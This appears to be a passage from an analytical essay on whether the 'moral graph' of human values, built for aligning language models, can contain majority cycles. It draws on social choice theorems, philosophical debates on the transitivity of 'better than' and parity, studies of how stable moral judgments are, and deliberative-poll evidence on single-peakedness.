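Random assignment would largely solve the problem. If the institute had given each pair to a random sample of participants, their answers would have estimated what all 500 thought, and the two-thirds limit would have applied to that estimate. Suppose each person's full set of judgments contains no cycle, and separate random groups of 15 judge each of the three arrows. The chance that all 45 answers fit the cycle is at most (2/3)⁴⁵, or about one in 84 million.

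But the trial matched stories to each participant's own value. People whose cards are about schoolwork might compare discipline with curiosity, while people whose cards are about home life compare curiosity with family environment. These two groups may well see all three values differently, in which case their verdicts need not be consistent with each other.

If each person's few judgments all came from one shared ranking of the values, no cycle could arise, but agreement on separate pairs does not show that such a ranking exists. A better test would give each participant three stories, one for each pair among the same three values. It would take participants no longer than the original trial, and it would show how often majority judgments form cycles and how often an individual's do.

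### Better rules for partial judgments

Perhaps some rule other than majority voting could combine partial judgments without creating cycles, but Endriss and Grandi's generalisation of Arrow's theorem limits what such a rule could do. Their paper *Collective Rationality in Graph Aggregation* examines which groups can win under any rule that treats each arrow separately. A group wins if an arrow enters the combined graph when exactly the members of that group have drawn it.

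If the combined graph must always be transitive, a group that can win on one pair can win on all of them. Suppose a group can place A above B. Let everyone place B above C, but only the group's members place A above B and A above C. The combined graph then has A above B and B above C, so by transitivity it must also have A above C, even though only the group supports that ranking. Repeating this step extends the group's power to every other pair.

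Transitivity also gives power to smaller groups. In Condorcet's example, the first and third judges place curiosity above family environment, and the first and second place family environment above discipline. If both pairs of judges can win, transitivity requires the rule to place curiosity above discipline, though only the first judge holds that view. In general, if two groups can each win, so can the people who belong to both. Repeatedly taking these overlaps leads to a smallest winning group, which is the oligarchy in Endriss and Grandi's theorem. An arrow appears in the result only if every member of the oligarchy draws it. If the rule must also rank every pair, the oligarchy can have only one member, because two members who disagreed would leave a pair unranked.

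Partial judgments therefore offer only a limited escape, because a rule that need not rank every pair can avoid a dictator but still needs an oligarchy. This would have been useless in the trial. Nobody judged more than three pairs, so no oligarchy could have produced more than three arrows, and an oligarchy of all 500 participants would have produced none.

Keeping every arrow anyone draws would avoid this shortage, but the combined graph may not be transitive, as a simple example from Endriss and Grandi shows. If one person places only *x* above *y*, and another places only *y* above *z*, each person's graph is transitive, but the combined graph lacks the arrow between *x* and *z*. A third person who places only *z* above *x* would complete a cycle.

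The theorem depends on transitivity forcing new arrows into the graph. Acyclicity only forbids some combinations of arrows, so the proof does not apply to it. The conclusion doesn't apply either, as the supermajority rule shows. A threshold of 495 out of 500 people prevents every cycle among 85 values. The rule decides each arrow separately and does not create an oligarchy, although any six people can block an arrow.

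Blocking power is harder to avoid with fewer people. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) examines rules that never produce cycles and that meet Arrow's conditions of allowing every profile, respecting unanimity and judging each pair separately. Under such a rule, when there are more options than people, at least one person must be able to veto some pairs, and the share of pairs that person can veto approaches 100% as the number of options grows. The trial had more people than values, but a committee of 15 working through 85 values would face this problem.

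The organisers could also add arrows one at a time and let earlier decisions constrain later ones. Dietrich and List show that this never produces a contradiction, but that the result can depend on the order of the questions. If the three judges first compare curiosity with family environment, and then family environment with discipline, they must conclude that curiosity is wiser than discipline, although two of them disagree. If they compare discipline with curiosity first, they reach the opposite verdict. The organisers can be certain that the order won't reverse a verdict only if the threshold is already high enough to prevent contradictions. Where the order matters, people may also gain by misreporting their judgments.

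Another possibility is to work out each person's full ranking before combining anything. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, apply this idea to debates in which each argument appeals to a value. In their example, experts argue over a ban on diesel cars, and each expert disregards an objection if it appeals to a value they consider less important than that of the argument it attacks. The remaining objections form a graph for each expert, with an arrow from each objection to the argument it attacks. Lisowski and colleagues prove that combining these graphs arrow by arrow, under some natural conditions, can produce a graph that fits no ranking of the values. They propose extracting a ranking from each expert's graph and combining the rankings instead.

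In the moral graph, many rankings fit the same few judgments. Three judgments about three separate pairs are compatible with one in eight of all possible rankings of the 85 values. Any method that filled in the rest of a participant's ranking would add opinions the participant never gave.

### How surprising is one small cycle?

How impressive it is to find only one small cycle depends on how many could have appeared. Klingefjord and colleagues give no baseline, so the figures below are rough estimates based on the size of the graph.

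A loop here is any closed path of arrows, regardless of their direction. Connecting 85 values takes at least 84 arrows, and with exactly 84 there are no loops. Each extra arrow adds one independent loop. So if the trial's 100 arrows join 100 different pairs in one connected graph, the graph has 16 independent loops, and perhaps more in total, because loops that share an arrow combine into others.

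A loop is a cycle only if all its arrows point the same way round. If coin tosses decided the directions, a loop of *k* arrows would have 2^*k* equally likely patterns, and 2 of them would be cycles.

| Arrows in each loop | Chance that a loop is a cycle | Expected cycles among 16 loops | Chance of one cycle or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 4 | 6% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 2 | 39% |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 1 | 74% |

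The last column assumes that no two loops share an arrow. If the loops are triangles, one cycle is clearly fewer than chance would usually produce. If they have five arrows each, one cycle is exactly the average expected by chance.

A loop counts as a cycle only if all its arrows apply in the same context, which lowers these figures further. Curiosity could be wiser than discipline when a child lacks motivation and less wise when the child is in danger, without contradiction. If half the loops mix contexts, the expected number of cycles halves. And if the October report's lower count of at most 69 arrows is right, the graph need not contain any loops.

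Apart from coin tosses, the arrows could reflect GPT-4's choices rather than human agreement. If participants tended to approve of whatever change a story described, the arrows would mostly follow the directions that GPT-4 chose. If those choices followed a fairly consistent ranking of values by wisdom, the graph would contain few cycles whatever the participants believed.

The small number of votes adds to the uncertainty, since at most 1,500 votes spread over 100 arrows give about 15 for each. If 12 of the 15 agree, that is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for the wider population runs from roughly 52% to 96%, even if the judges are a random sample. An arrow would need 14 of its 15 votes before we could be confident that more than two thirds of people support it. Even 15 out of 15 gives a lower limit of 78%, below the 80% that rules out five-step cycles. Larger samples narrow the interval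 only slowly. With 40 votes out of 50, it still starts at about 66%.

Small samples can also create cycles that do not exist in the population. Suppose the population's majority verdicts on three values are transitive, but each has only 60% support. With 15 judges per pair, the sample majority would differ from the population majority on any given pair 21% of the time, and the three verdicts would form a cycle 17% of the time.

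The institute's test for opposing minorities would catch most of these errors. If it kept only arrows with at least 12 of 15 votes on one side, a pair with 60% support would get a wrong arrow 0.2% of the time, a correct arrow 9% of the time, and no arrow the rest of the time. On closely divided pairs, such a test therefore prevents cycles mainly by leaving the pairs out of the graph.

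## Whether one person's judgments of wisdom form an ordering

The argument that large majorities prevent cycles assumed that no participant's own judgments form a cycle. Most domain restrictions make the stronger assumption that each person's judgments are transitive, and often that they are also complete, meaning that for every pair of values the person either ranks one above the other or calls them tied. Judgments of wisdom may lack these properties because of what "wiser than" means, or because people's judgments fluctuate.

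When every judge ranks curiosity above discipline, the three parenting values avoid a majority cycle only because each judge's ranking is transitive. Suppose two judges think curiosity is wiser than discipline and discipline is wiser than family environment, but see no gain either way when they compare curiosity with family environment directly. A third judge ranks family environment first, then curiosity, then discipline. Curiosity beats discipline by 3 votes to 0, discipline beats family environment by 2 to 1, and family environment beats curiosity by 1 to 0. The group's judgments form a cycle, although no single judge's do. The last verdict holds if the rule only compares votes for and against, but not if it requires support from more than half of all judges.

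### Balancing and clarifying

The moral graph's definition allows value A to be wiser than value B either by balancing B with other concerns or by clarifying it. Chains of balancing behave well. Here are three invented values cards for the parent whose son refuses to do his homework:

- "Firm Rules" attends to whether the homework gets done.
- "Fair Rules" attends to that and to whether the boy accepts the rules as fair.
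- "Sustainable Rules" attends to both and to whether he gets enough sleep.

A parent who chooses by "Sustainable Rules" still attends to everything on the other two cards and needs neither of them. Each step lengthens the list of concerns, so the chain can never return to its start.

However, a value can list a concern without giving it enough weight, and the definition of Klingefjord and colleagues requires A to balance B "adequately". If the parent adds ten more concerns, each addition may seem reasonable while homework gradually loses almost all its weight. The parent might then want "Firm Rules" back. Transitivity would fail, but balancing would still not form a cycle, because the shortest list does not contain the longest.

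Clarification is riskier because it can drop a concern. Suppose the parent sees two good things in each of three values, and the third value is letting the boy play freely.

| | Achievement | Enjoyment | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Yes | | Yes |
| Curiosity | Yes | Yes | |
| Free play | | Yes | Yes |

The parent begins with discipline, decides that its real point was achievement, and concludes that curiosity is a better route to achievement. Later the parent decides that the real point of curiosity was enjoyment, which free play provides more directly, and no longer considers achievement. The boy already spends all his time at his computer, so a parent who chose by free play alone would soon have reason to want discipline again. Another clarification could even lead back to discipline, if the parent decides that the real point of play was concentration and that regular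 practice trains it better.

The parent has not contradicted himself, because each step makes a claim about the point of a different value. If a single good, such as achievement, settled every comparison, the parent could rank all three values by how well they promote it, and there would be no cycle. But the language model in the trial looked for a shared good separately for each pair, so it could name achievement when comparing discipline with curiosity and a different good when comparing curiosity with another value.

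Balancing and clarifying can also form a cycle together. A parent might move from "Firm Rules" to "Sustainable Rules" by adding concerns, feel lost among them, and decide that the homework was what really mattered all along. The definition therefore rules out cycles only if balancing is the sole way for one value to be wiser than another.

### Gains that cannot be argued in reverse

Klingefjord and colleagues take the idea of clarification from the philosopher Charles Taylor. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor argues that even when two sides of a moral dispute share no external standard, we can sometimes settle it by examining the move from one position to the other. The move is a gain if someone can give a convincing account of it as an advance in understanding, and nobody can give an equally convincing account of the reverse move as an advance.

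One of his examples comes from physics. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. Theories of inertia solved the problem and explained why the Aristotelians had been stuck, and the Aristotelians could not do the same in return. In another example, Joe resents Anne and assumes that love excludes resentment, so he isn't sure that he loves her. Once he sees that the two can coexist, he is sure that he does. He trusts his new judgment because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

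Taylor's test ensures that nobody can rightly judge A wiser than B and also B wiser than A. It would also rule out longer cycles if every step removed an error and no step brought one back, but Taylor doesn't promise this. He thinks that even a real gain may involve losing some goods of an earlier way of life, and a later step could then recover what an earlier one lost. He also describes his arguments as purely comparative, so an argument that Y is better than X may imply nothing for people who hold a third position.

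A gain may also be visible only to people who have been through it. Taylor argues that neither the older science nor its successor would have won a debate between them before either had produced results. Similarly, a parent who has moved from discipline to curiosity and then to some third value may recognise each step as a gain, while someone who compares the third value directly with discipline may not be able to tell which is wiser. That person would resemble the two judges who made the group's cycle possible by giving no judgment on one pair.

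The trial did not hold its arrows to Taylor's full standard, which also requires the reverse story to fail.

### Is even "better than" transitive?

Some philosophers doubt that "better than" is transitive. Larry Temkin's *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996) and Stuart Rachels's *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998) describe chains of pains. A year of torture seems better than many years of slightly milder pain, which seem better than a far longer period of even milder pain. After enough steps, the chain reaches a faint ache that lasts for an immense time. If "better than" is transitive, the year of torture must be better than the ache, but most people judge the ache better.

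Temkin explains this by arguing that which consideration matters most depends on what we compare. Duration matters most when we compare two similar pains, but intensity matters most when we compare torture with a faint ache. The chain from discipline to curiosity to free play has the same structure, since a different good matters most at each step.

John Broome replies in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that transitivity is part of what a comparative means. If one stone is heavier than a second, and the second is heavier than a third, the first must be heavier than the third, and "better" works the same way. So one of the judgments in the chain of pains must be mistaken. Broome suspects the judgments about immense quantities, because we have little reason to trust our intuitions about them.

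His reply is persuasive for "wiser" in its ordinary sense, in which one person has more wisdom than another. But it does not cover the moral graph's definition, which depends on whether someone who has learned to choose by A still needs B. Needing is not a comparative. For example, someone who buys a car may no longer need a bicycle, and someone who then buys a rail pass may no longer need the car, but may need the bicycle again to reach the station. The chain of three values also involves no immense quantities that might distort our intuitions.

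Participants in the trial may have had the ordinary meaning in mind. If so, Broome's argument would apply to their judgments, but the arrows would not mean what the designers defined them to mean.

### Values on a par

Completeness is less plausible than transitivity. The trial provides a counterexample, since participants left the pair of curiosity and family environment unranked. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that there is no obvious balancing value for deciding when each applies and why, and that both are important in their own way.

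The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose idea of a "more comprehensive value" inspired the balancing part of the definition, has given a reason not to record this as a tie. *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such things "on a par". Her best-known example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems the greater artist, but if they were exactly equal, a slightly better Mozart would have to be greater than Michelangelo, and he doesn't seem to be.

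A small improvement to one of the two parenting values has the same result. Suppose someone adds a useful item to the curiosity card, such as a check that the boy understands what his homework is for. The new card is wiser than the old one, but few people would conclude that it must also be wiser than fostering a healthy family environment. For anyone who would not, the original two values were not tied.

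This test alone does not show that the two values are comparable. Andersson (2016) explains in *Parity and Comparability* that Chang must also show that such items are not incomparable and that vague language does not fully explain the puzzle. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, she starts with a sculptor so bad that he is clearly worse than Mozart, and improves him in small steps until he matches Michelangelo. She argues that no single small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". The argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

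For the moral graph, this dispute matters less than whether a person's remaining judgments are transitive. Rabinowicz's *Modeling Parity and Incomparability* bases its account on the preferences it is reasonable to have. Applied to wisdom, the account allows a person to regard several rankings of values as reasonable. The person judges A wiser than B only if all those rankings place A above B, and considers the two on a par if some place A higher and others place B higher. If every ranking is transitive, so are the person's judgments of "wiser than", even though they leave some pairs unranked.

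Being on a par is not transitive. The original and improved curiosity cards can each be on a par with the family environment card, even though the improved card is wiser than the original. So the moral graph's designers are right to leave out an arrow when people see no gain in either direction, because recording a tie would add information that nobody gave.

On this account, the two judges who allowed the group's cycle would be making a mistake by not judging between curiosity and family environment. If every ranking they consider reasonable places curiosity above discipline and discipline above family environment, then every one also places curiosity above family environment. But leaving out that judgment need not be a mistake if a different good decides each comparison, as in the chain of clarifications.

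### How consistent are people's moral judgments?

The trial provides almost no evidence about whether one person's judgments are transitive. Klingefjord and colleagues say in a footnote that transitivity seems to hold for at least one "step", based on their survey about whether each participant's value was placed fairly between its two neighbours. A test of transitivity would also have asked whether the neighbour placed above the participant's value was wiser than the one placed below it.

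An experiment on a very different moral question comes closer to a direct test. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war it was certain to win. Bombing civilians would shorten the war and save a larger number of soldiers. In each of 21 scenarios, participants chose among combinations of civilian and military deaths. They repeated the task after the researchers changed who supported the war or had volunteered to fight.

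Each choice implies that the chosen combination felt at least as right as the others on offer. A participant was inconsistent if a chain of choices implied that one combination was at least as right as another, and a further choice implied the opposite. Depending on the description of the war, between 71% and 78% of participants were never inconsistent. Simulated participants who answered at random typically produced 61 inconsistencies. Some real participants could not have been inconsistent, because they always spared every civilian or always saved every soldier. But even among those who chose compromises, about 60% were never inconsistent.

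This is good evidence that people can balance two fixed concerns in an orderly way. The balance also depended on context. In the model that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers, civilians received 61% of the weight when nobody had chosen to take part, and 80% when the soldiers were volunteers. This supports the moral graph's practice of tying each arrow to a context. But we can learn little from the experiment about clarification, where the concerns can change from one comparison to the next.

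Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) also asked people the same moral questions more than once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, they showed participants pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the details changed to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covered 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time. Their answers were less stable when each patient had several advantages over the other.

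*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, smaller version with up to ten sessions. In its main study, 52 people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on disputed cases, and at most 1% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed. Only five never changed an answer. Answers were least stable when people seemed to give the two patients nearly equal priority. People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so haste probably doesn't explain the changes.

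The pattern also appears in moral judgments that don't involve kidneys. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in six situations, then asked them again about a week later. On average, 14% of the answers moved from one side of the scale to the other.

These people's answers were far from random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring a person's consistency by how often they give the same answer when a question is repeated. With two possible answers, a rate near 50% suggests the person has no real opinion. The published accounts of the moral graph trial give no comparable figure for its participants.

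### Unsteady answers and real cycles

Someone whose views form an ordering can still look inconsistent if their answers are unsteady. Suppose a person's real view is that A is wiser than B and B is wiser than C, but each answer has an independent chance *e* of being wrong. The three answers form a cycle if only the answer about A and C is wrong, or if only that answer is right. The probability of a cycle is therefore *e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*). Error rates of 6% and 20%, the range in the work of Keswani and colleagues, would produce apparent cycles about 6% and 16% of the time. The true rate would probably be lower, because A and C are further apart and so easier to compare. If people made errors 20% of the time on the two closer pairs but only 6% of the time on A and C, about 8% would appear to hold a cycle.

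Majority voting removes most errors of this kind. If 15 judges share the same view of a pair and each has an independent 20% chance of giving the wrong answer, the majority will be wrong only 0.4% of the time. But more votes will not remove a cycle that comes from the meaning of "wiser than". If most people find each step convincing from discipline to curiosity, curiosity to free play, and free play back to discipline, a larger sample will produce the same cycle.

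Not every changed answer is an error. Keswani and colleagues found that about half of their participants tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. The participants may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, which is close to clarification in the moral graph. The researchers could not tell which from the choices alone. If people do learn this way, combining their earlier and later answers could create a cycle that they never held at any one time.

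Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by giving each participant all three pairs in a chain, asking for reasons, and repeating the questions a week or two later. Cycles caused by careless answers should mostly disappear or change direction the second time. If the same cycle returned, and the participant cited a different good for each step, the definition of "wiser than" would be the likely cause.

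## Single-peaked judgments: deliberative polls and values that balance two sides

The three judges of curiosity, family environment and discipline each had a consistent ranking, yet their majority verdicts formed a cycle. Single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948 in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-Making*, prevents such cycles even when people disagree completely about which option is best.

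### Black's condition and the median person

Suppose five parents must agree on how many hours a day a ten-year-old may spend at his computer, and the options are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. These options lie on a line, and Black's condition requires each parent to rank options lower the further they are from the parent's favourite on each side. A parent whose favourite is 1 must rank 2 above 3 and 3 above 4, but may rank 0 anywhere below 1 because it is on the other side of the favourite.

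Suppose the five parents' favourites are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4 hours. The median parent, with two others on each side, wants 1 hour, and 1 hour beats every rival. Against a longer time, the median parent and everyone below vote for 1 hour, because the longer time is further past their favourites. Against 0 hours, the median parent and everyone above vote for 1 hour. Each of these groups is always more than half. The same reasoning applies to other favourites and any odd number of people, so the median person's favourite wins.

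If we remove the winner, the remaining options still lie on a line and the rankings are still single-peaked, so one of them beats all the rest. Repeating this step produces a complete majority ranking without a cycle.

Some reasonable opinions do not fit the line. A parent who thinks that any limit will cause daily arguments might want no computer at all or, failing that, as much computer time as possible. That parent ranks 0 first, 4 second and everything between them lower. But *Two concepts of agreement* (List 2002) cites work from around 1970 which found that majority verdicts were still likely to be consistent even if only 75% of people, or fewer, fitted one line.

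### Sen's condition on every three options

Amartya Sen proved in 1966 that a weaker condition, value restriction, is enough. It requires that among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks best, one that nobody ranks worst, or one that nobody ranks in the middle.

To see why this works, suppose everyone ranks A, B and C without ties, and majorities place A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each majority contains more than half the people, so any two majorities share at least one member. Someone in both the first and second majorities must rank the options A-B-C. Someone in both the second and third must rank them B-C-A, and someone in both the third and first must rank them C-A-B. A cycle therefore needs all three rankings, which together put each option in first, second and last place. If even one option never appears in one of those places, the cycle cannot occur.

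Single-peakedness meets Sen's condition because, of any three options on the line, the middle one is "never worst", meaning that nobody ranks it last. A person whose favourite is the middle option, or lies to its left, must rank the middle option above the one on its right, and a person whose favourite lies to its right must rank it above the one on its left.

Checking every set of three options for cycles is enough to rule out longer cycles too, provided that the number of people is odd and they all give complete rankings. Suppose majorities rank A above B, B above C, C above D, and D above A. A majority must also rank either A or C above the other. If C ranks above A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A ranks above C, then A, C and D form one.

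### Values that both sides judge wiser

A balancing value is one that holders of two opposed values both judge wiser than their own. Klingefjord and colleagues use these values to settle conflicts that are not just misunderstandings. A balancing value might show how to act on both values at once, or identify a third thing that is closer to the underlying issue. They do not connect this idea with Sen's condition, but the condition gives a reason to expect balancing values to help prevent cycles.

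Consider the Christian girl who asks ChatGPT about an abortion. Two values from the trial pull in different directions:

- A: encourage her to make her own choice, without imposing any other agenda.
- B: help her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

Now add an invented value, C (no longer curiosity), which is to help her find people who have faced the same choice and will talk it through without pressing her either way. Anyone who holds A and judges C wiser than A cannot rank C last, and neither can anyone who holds B and judges C wiser than B. If nobody else ranks C last either, these three values cannot produce a cycle.

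Four of the six possible rankings keep C out of last place. Here is how 15 judges might divide among them.

| Ranking | Judges | C or A? | C or B? | A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-A-B | 4 | C | C | A |
| C-B-A | 3 | C | C | B |
| A-C-B | 4 | A | C | A |
| B-C-A | 4 | C | B | B |
| Majority | 15 | C, 11 to 4 | C, 11 to 4 | A, 8 to 7 |

The majority ranks C first, then A, then B. We would expect the first two rankings from people who accept the balancing value but still think their own value wiser than their opponents'. The ranking A-C-B could come from a holder of A who doesn't accept C, or from a holder of B who has come to see both other values as wiser.

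However the judges divide among these four rankings, majority voting can't produce a cycle, but C can still lose. If eight judges rank the values A-C-B and seven rank them B-C-A, then A beats C, C beats B and A beats B, each by 8 votes to 7. These four rankings are also exactly the ones that are single-peaked on a line with C between A and B, so a balancing value has the same effect as a middle position even if nobody thinks of it as a compromise.

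This protection covers only one set of three values. Suppose the judges in the original cycle all judge a fourth value wiser than curiosity, family environment and discipline. No set of three that includes the fourth value can form a cycle, but the original three still do. A trainer who needs only the wisest value could ignore that cycle, but one who sorts a model's answers by the position of every value could not. The trial's 85 values form 98,770 sets of three, and Sen's condition must hold in each.

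The evidence that balancing values exist is also weaker than it first appears. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report described "many instances" in which a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values but each judged the same third value wiser than their own. The institute found these instances by searching its data for that pattern.

One Republican and one Democrat are enough for a match. Neither had to compare the two original values, so a match doesn't establish that those values were opposed. They may have been two different concerns that the third value happened to improve on. The search also didn't cover whether other participants ranked the third value last. It is encouraging that particular people on both sides moved towards the same value, but Sen's condition concerns everyone who judges the three values.

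### What a weekend of discussion does to rankings

The moral graph trial did not collect rankings, so nobody can calculate how close its participants' judgments were to being single-peaked. Deliberative polls provide better evidence. Organisers interview a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing material. Participants then spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts who disagree. At the end they answer the interview questions again.

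*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analysed nine of these polls. Electricity companies in Texas commissioned six, and the other three took place in Australia, Britain and New Haven, Connecticut. Participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues.

The rankings in a large group almost never all fit a single line, so List and colleagues measured how close each group came. For every possible order of the options along a line, they calculated the share of people whose rankings fit that order, then recorded the largest share.

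This share has a minimum above zero. In a ranking that fits a given line, the worst option must lie at one of the two ends, the next worst at one end of what remains, and so on. With *k* options, this gives *k* − 1 choices between two ends, so 2^(*k* − 1) of the *k*! possible rankings fit. Averaged over all possible lines, the share of people who fit is therefore 2^(*k* − 1)/*k*!, and the best line must fit at least that share. The minimum is 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five, if nobody reports a tie.

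| Issue | Prior public attention | Options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policy, SWEPCO | Low | 4 | 41% | 56% |
| Electricity policy, CPL | Low | 4 | 39% | 52% |
| Electricity policy, WTU | Low | 4 | 37% | 50% |
| Electricity policy, Entergy | Low | 4 | 64% | 69% |
| Electricity policy, HL&P | Low | 4 | 52% | 68% |
| Electricity policy, SPS | Low | 4 | 56% | 65% |
| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | Low | 4 | 52% | 80% |
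| Electricity goals, SWEPCO | Moderate | 5 | 24% | 36% |
| Electricity goals, CPL | Moderate | 4 | 44% | 58% |
| Electricity goals, WTU | Moderate | 5 | 24% | 33% |
| Airport expansion, New Haven | High | 3 | 77% | 81% |
| Australian head of state | High | 3 | 83% | 78% |
| British monarchy | High | 3 | 65% | 65% |

The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention and by 12 on moderately prominent ones, but fell by about 1 on the prominent ones. List and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people have already argued about prominent issues in everyday life. The prominent issues also had only three options, which left less room for improvement. But the pattern remained when List and colleagues measured each change as a fraction of the distance between the minimum and 100%, with average changes of 21,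 15 and −1 points respectively.

Part of the rise may have occurred just because people made up their minds, since a person without a single first choice doesn't meet Black's condition. In the SWEPCO poll on electricity policy, only 149 of the 232 participants had a single first choice before the weekend, compared with 224 afterwards. If we count only people with a first choice, the share that fitted the best line in this poll fell from 63% to 58%. It also fell in the CPL and WTU polls on policy, where many people had been undecided too. Across the ten less prominent issues, the average rise shrinks from 13 points to about 6. The share still rises on New Haven's tax revenue, from 57% to 82%.

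The polls also cannot show that discussion removes cycles at the top of the majority relation. On all thirteen issues, some option beat or tied with every other both before and after the weekend, even where only 24% of people had single-peaked rankings along a shared ordering of the options.

### Knowledge and the order of discussion

Participants may have learned to see the issue in a shared way, or they may have copied the rankings of politicians they trusted. To find out which, List and colleagues took the ten issues with enough factual questions and divided participants by how much they knew at the end of the weekend. They used final knowledge rather than knowledge gained because people who already knew a lot could show little improvement on a short test. They report essentially the same results using measured gains.

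| Average change in the share fitting one line | Less knowledgeable half | More knowledgeable half |
|---|---|---|
| Low prior attention | +13 points | +21 points |
| Moderate prior attention | +10 points | +13 points |
| High prior attention | −11 points | +8 points |

On every issue, the more knowledgeable participants' rankings moved closer to fitting a single line than the others' did. This suggests that learning contributed, although people who learn a lot in a weekend may also differ from the rest in education or interest. It is harder to explain why the fit got worse among less knowledgeable people on prominent issues. List and colleagues think this happened on two of those issues mainly because the best-fitting line changed over the weekend while many people kept rankings that suited the old one.

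The New Haven poll included an experiment, which Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues describe in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. The organisers randomly assigned participants to sixteen small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax revenue in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone answered the questionnaire before the weekend, between the two discussions and at the end.

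On tax revenue, the share that fitted one line rose by 21 points between the first and second questionnaires among people who had just discussed it, but by only 7 points among those who had discussed the airport. After the groups swapped topics, the share rose by 21 points among those now discussing tax revenue and fell by 2 points among those now discussing the airport. Both groups had received the same briefing material and answered the same questions, so most of the change came from discussing the issue.

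The changes on the airport issue were small in both halves. Farrar and colleagues point out that the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about expanding the airport in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

This is good evidence that discussion can bring rankings closer to single-peakedness, but tax revenue was an unusually favourable case. The four options had an obvious order, from no sharing, through voluntary sharing and state incentives, to compulsory sharing, which values cards lack. The moral graph's participants also never met one another and spent minutes on the process, not a weekend. Abortion, one of their topics, has had far more public attention than New Haven's airport.

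### Agreeing on the line and disagreeing about the answer

In the tax revenue poll, far more rankings fitted the line after the weekend, although first choices were about as scattered as before. Before the weekend, 43 people put full local control first, 14 voluntary sharing, 48 state incentives and 15 compulsory sharing. Afterwards the numbers were 23, 51, 44 and 12. Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues.

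List distinguishes "substantive" agreement, which is about the answer, from "meta-level" agreement, in which people share a dimension for thinking about the issue. He describes three steps by which discussion might lead to single-peaked rankings. First, people settle on one dimension, such as the trade-off between cost and pollution. Second, they agree where each option belongs on it, for instance that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Third, each person picks a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it. List considers the first step the hardest because it often requires agreement about what matters morally.

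Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that agreement on a shared line can be harder to achieve than agreement on the answer. If everyone judged policies only by how productive they were, and agreed on the facts, they would all rank the policies identically. For people to disagree along a shared line, there must be two opposed goods, such as productivity and fairness. People must also agree on what both words mean, on what each policy would achieve, and that each gain in one good is a loss in the other. By contrast, people can agree on a ranking for different reasons. A feminist who supports abortion rights might back a ban on a particular procedure because the procedure is unsafe, while others back the ban because they oppose all abortion.

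They also think the requirement works against pluralism. Much political argument is about what words like "equality" mean, and a shared dimension would settle this in advance. It would turn differences into direct opposition, and anyone whose ranking didn't fit could be accused of irrationality.

The objection is convincing about how much List's three steps require. It is weaker against single-peakedness itself, which depends only on people's final rankings. List says that a shared dimension is sufficient for single-peakedness but not necessary. This matters for balancing values, because the argument that C is never worst doesn't depend on why anyone accepts C. Someone who holds A may value the conversations because they leave the decision to the girl, while someone who holds B may value them because she won't face it alone. Values cards also reduce the problem of disputed words, since they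 list what a person should attend to.

However, their argument about opposed goods is awkward for the moral graph, because it implies that a line running from the least wise value to the wisest cannot explain how people disagree. Everyone asked for the wiser value is looking for the same end of that line, so if they agreed where each value belonged on it, their rankings would be identical. If people have different rankings that fit a single line, that line must order the values by something other than wisdom.

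Discussion can also make group rankings less consistent. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members could regard options as equally good. Deliberation tended to bring their rankings closer to being single-plateaued, a version of single-peakedness that allows a person several equal favourites. Majority verdicts remain transitive under that condition. But when the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create inconsistent group rankings instead of eliminating them, whether or not the participants came to share a dimension. A simulation cannot establish how biased real people are, but it is reasonable to expect people discussing abortion to be strongly attached to their own opinions.

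### A line for the abortion scenario

The most promising way to arrange the values in the abortion scenario is along a line from leaving the decision to the girl to having other people's judgment guide her. Encouraging her own choice without any other agenda belongs at one end. "Informed Autonomy" might come next, then helping her find people with more life experience, and at the far end "Religious Adherence", the card a participant accepted after writing that abortion would be murder.

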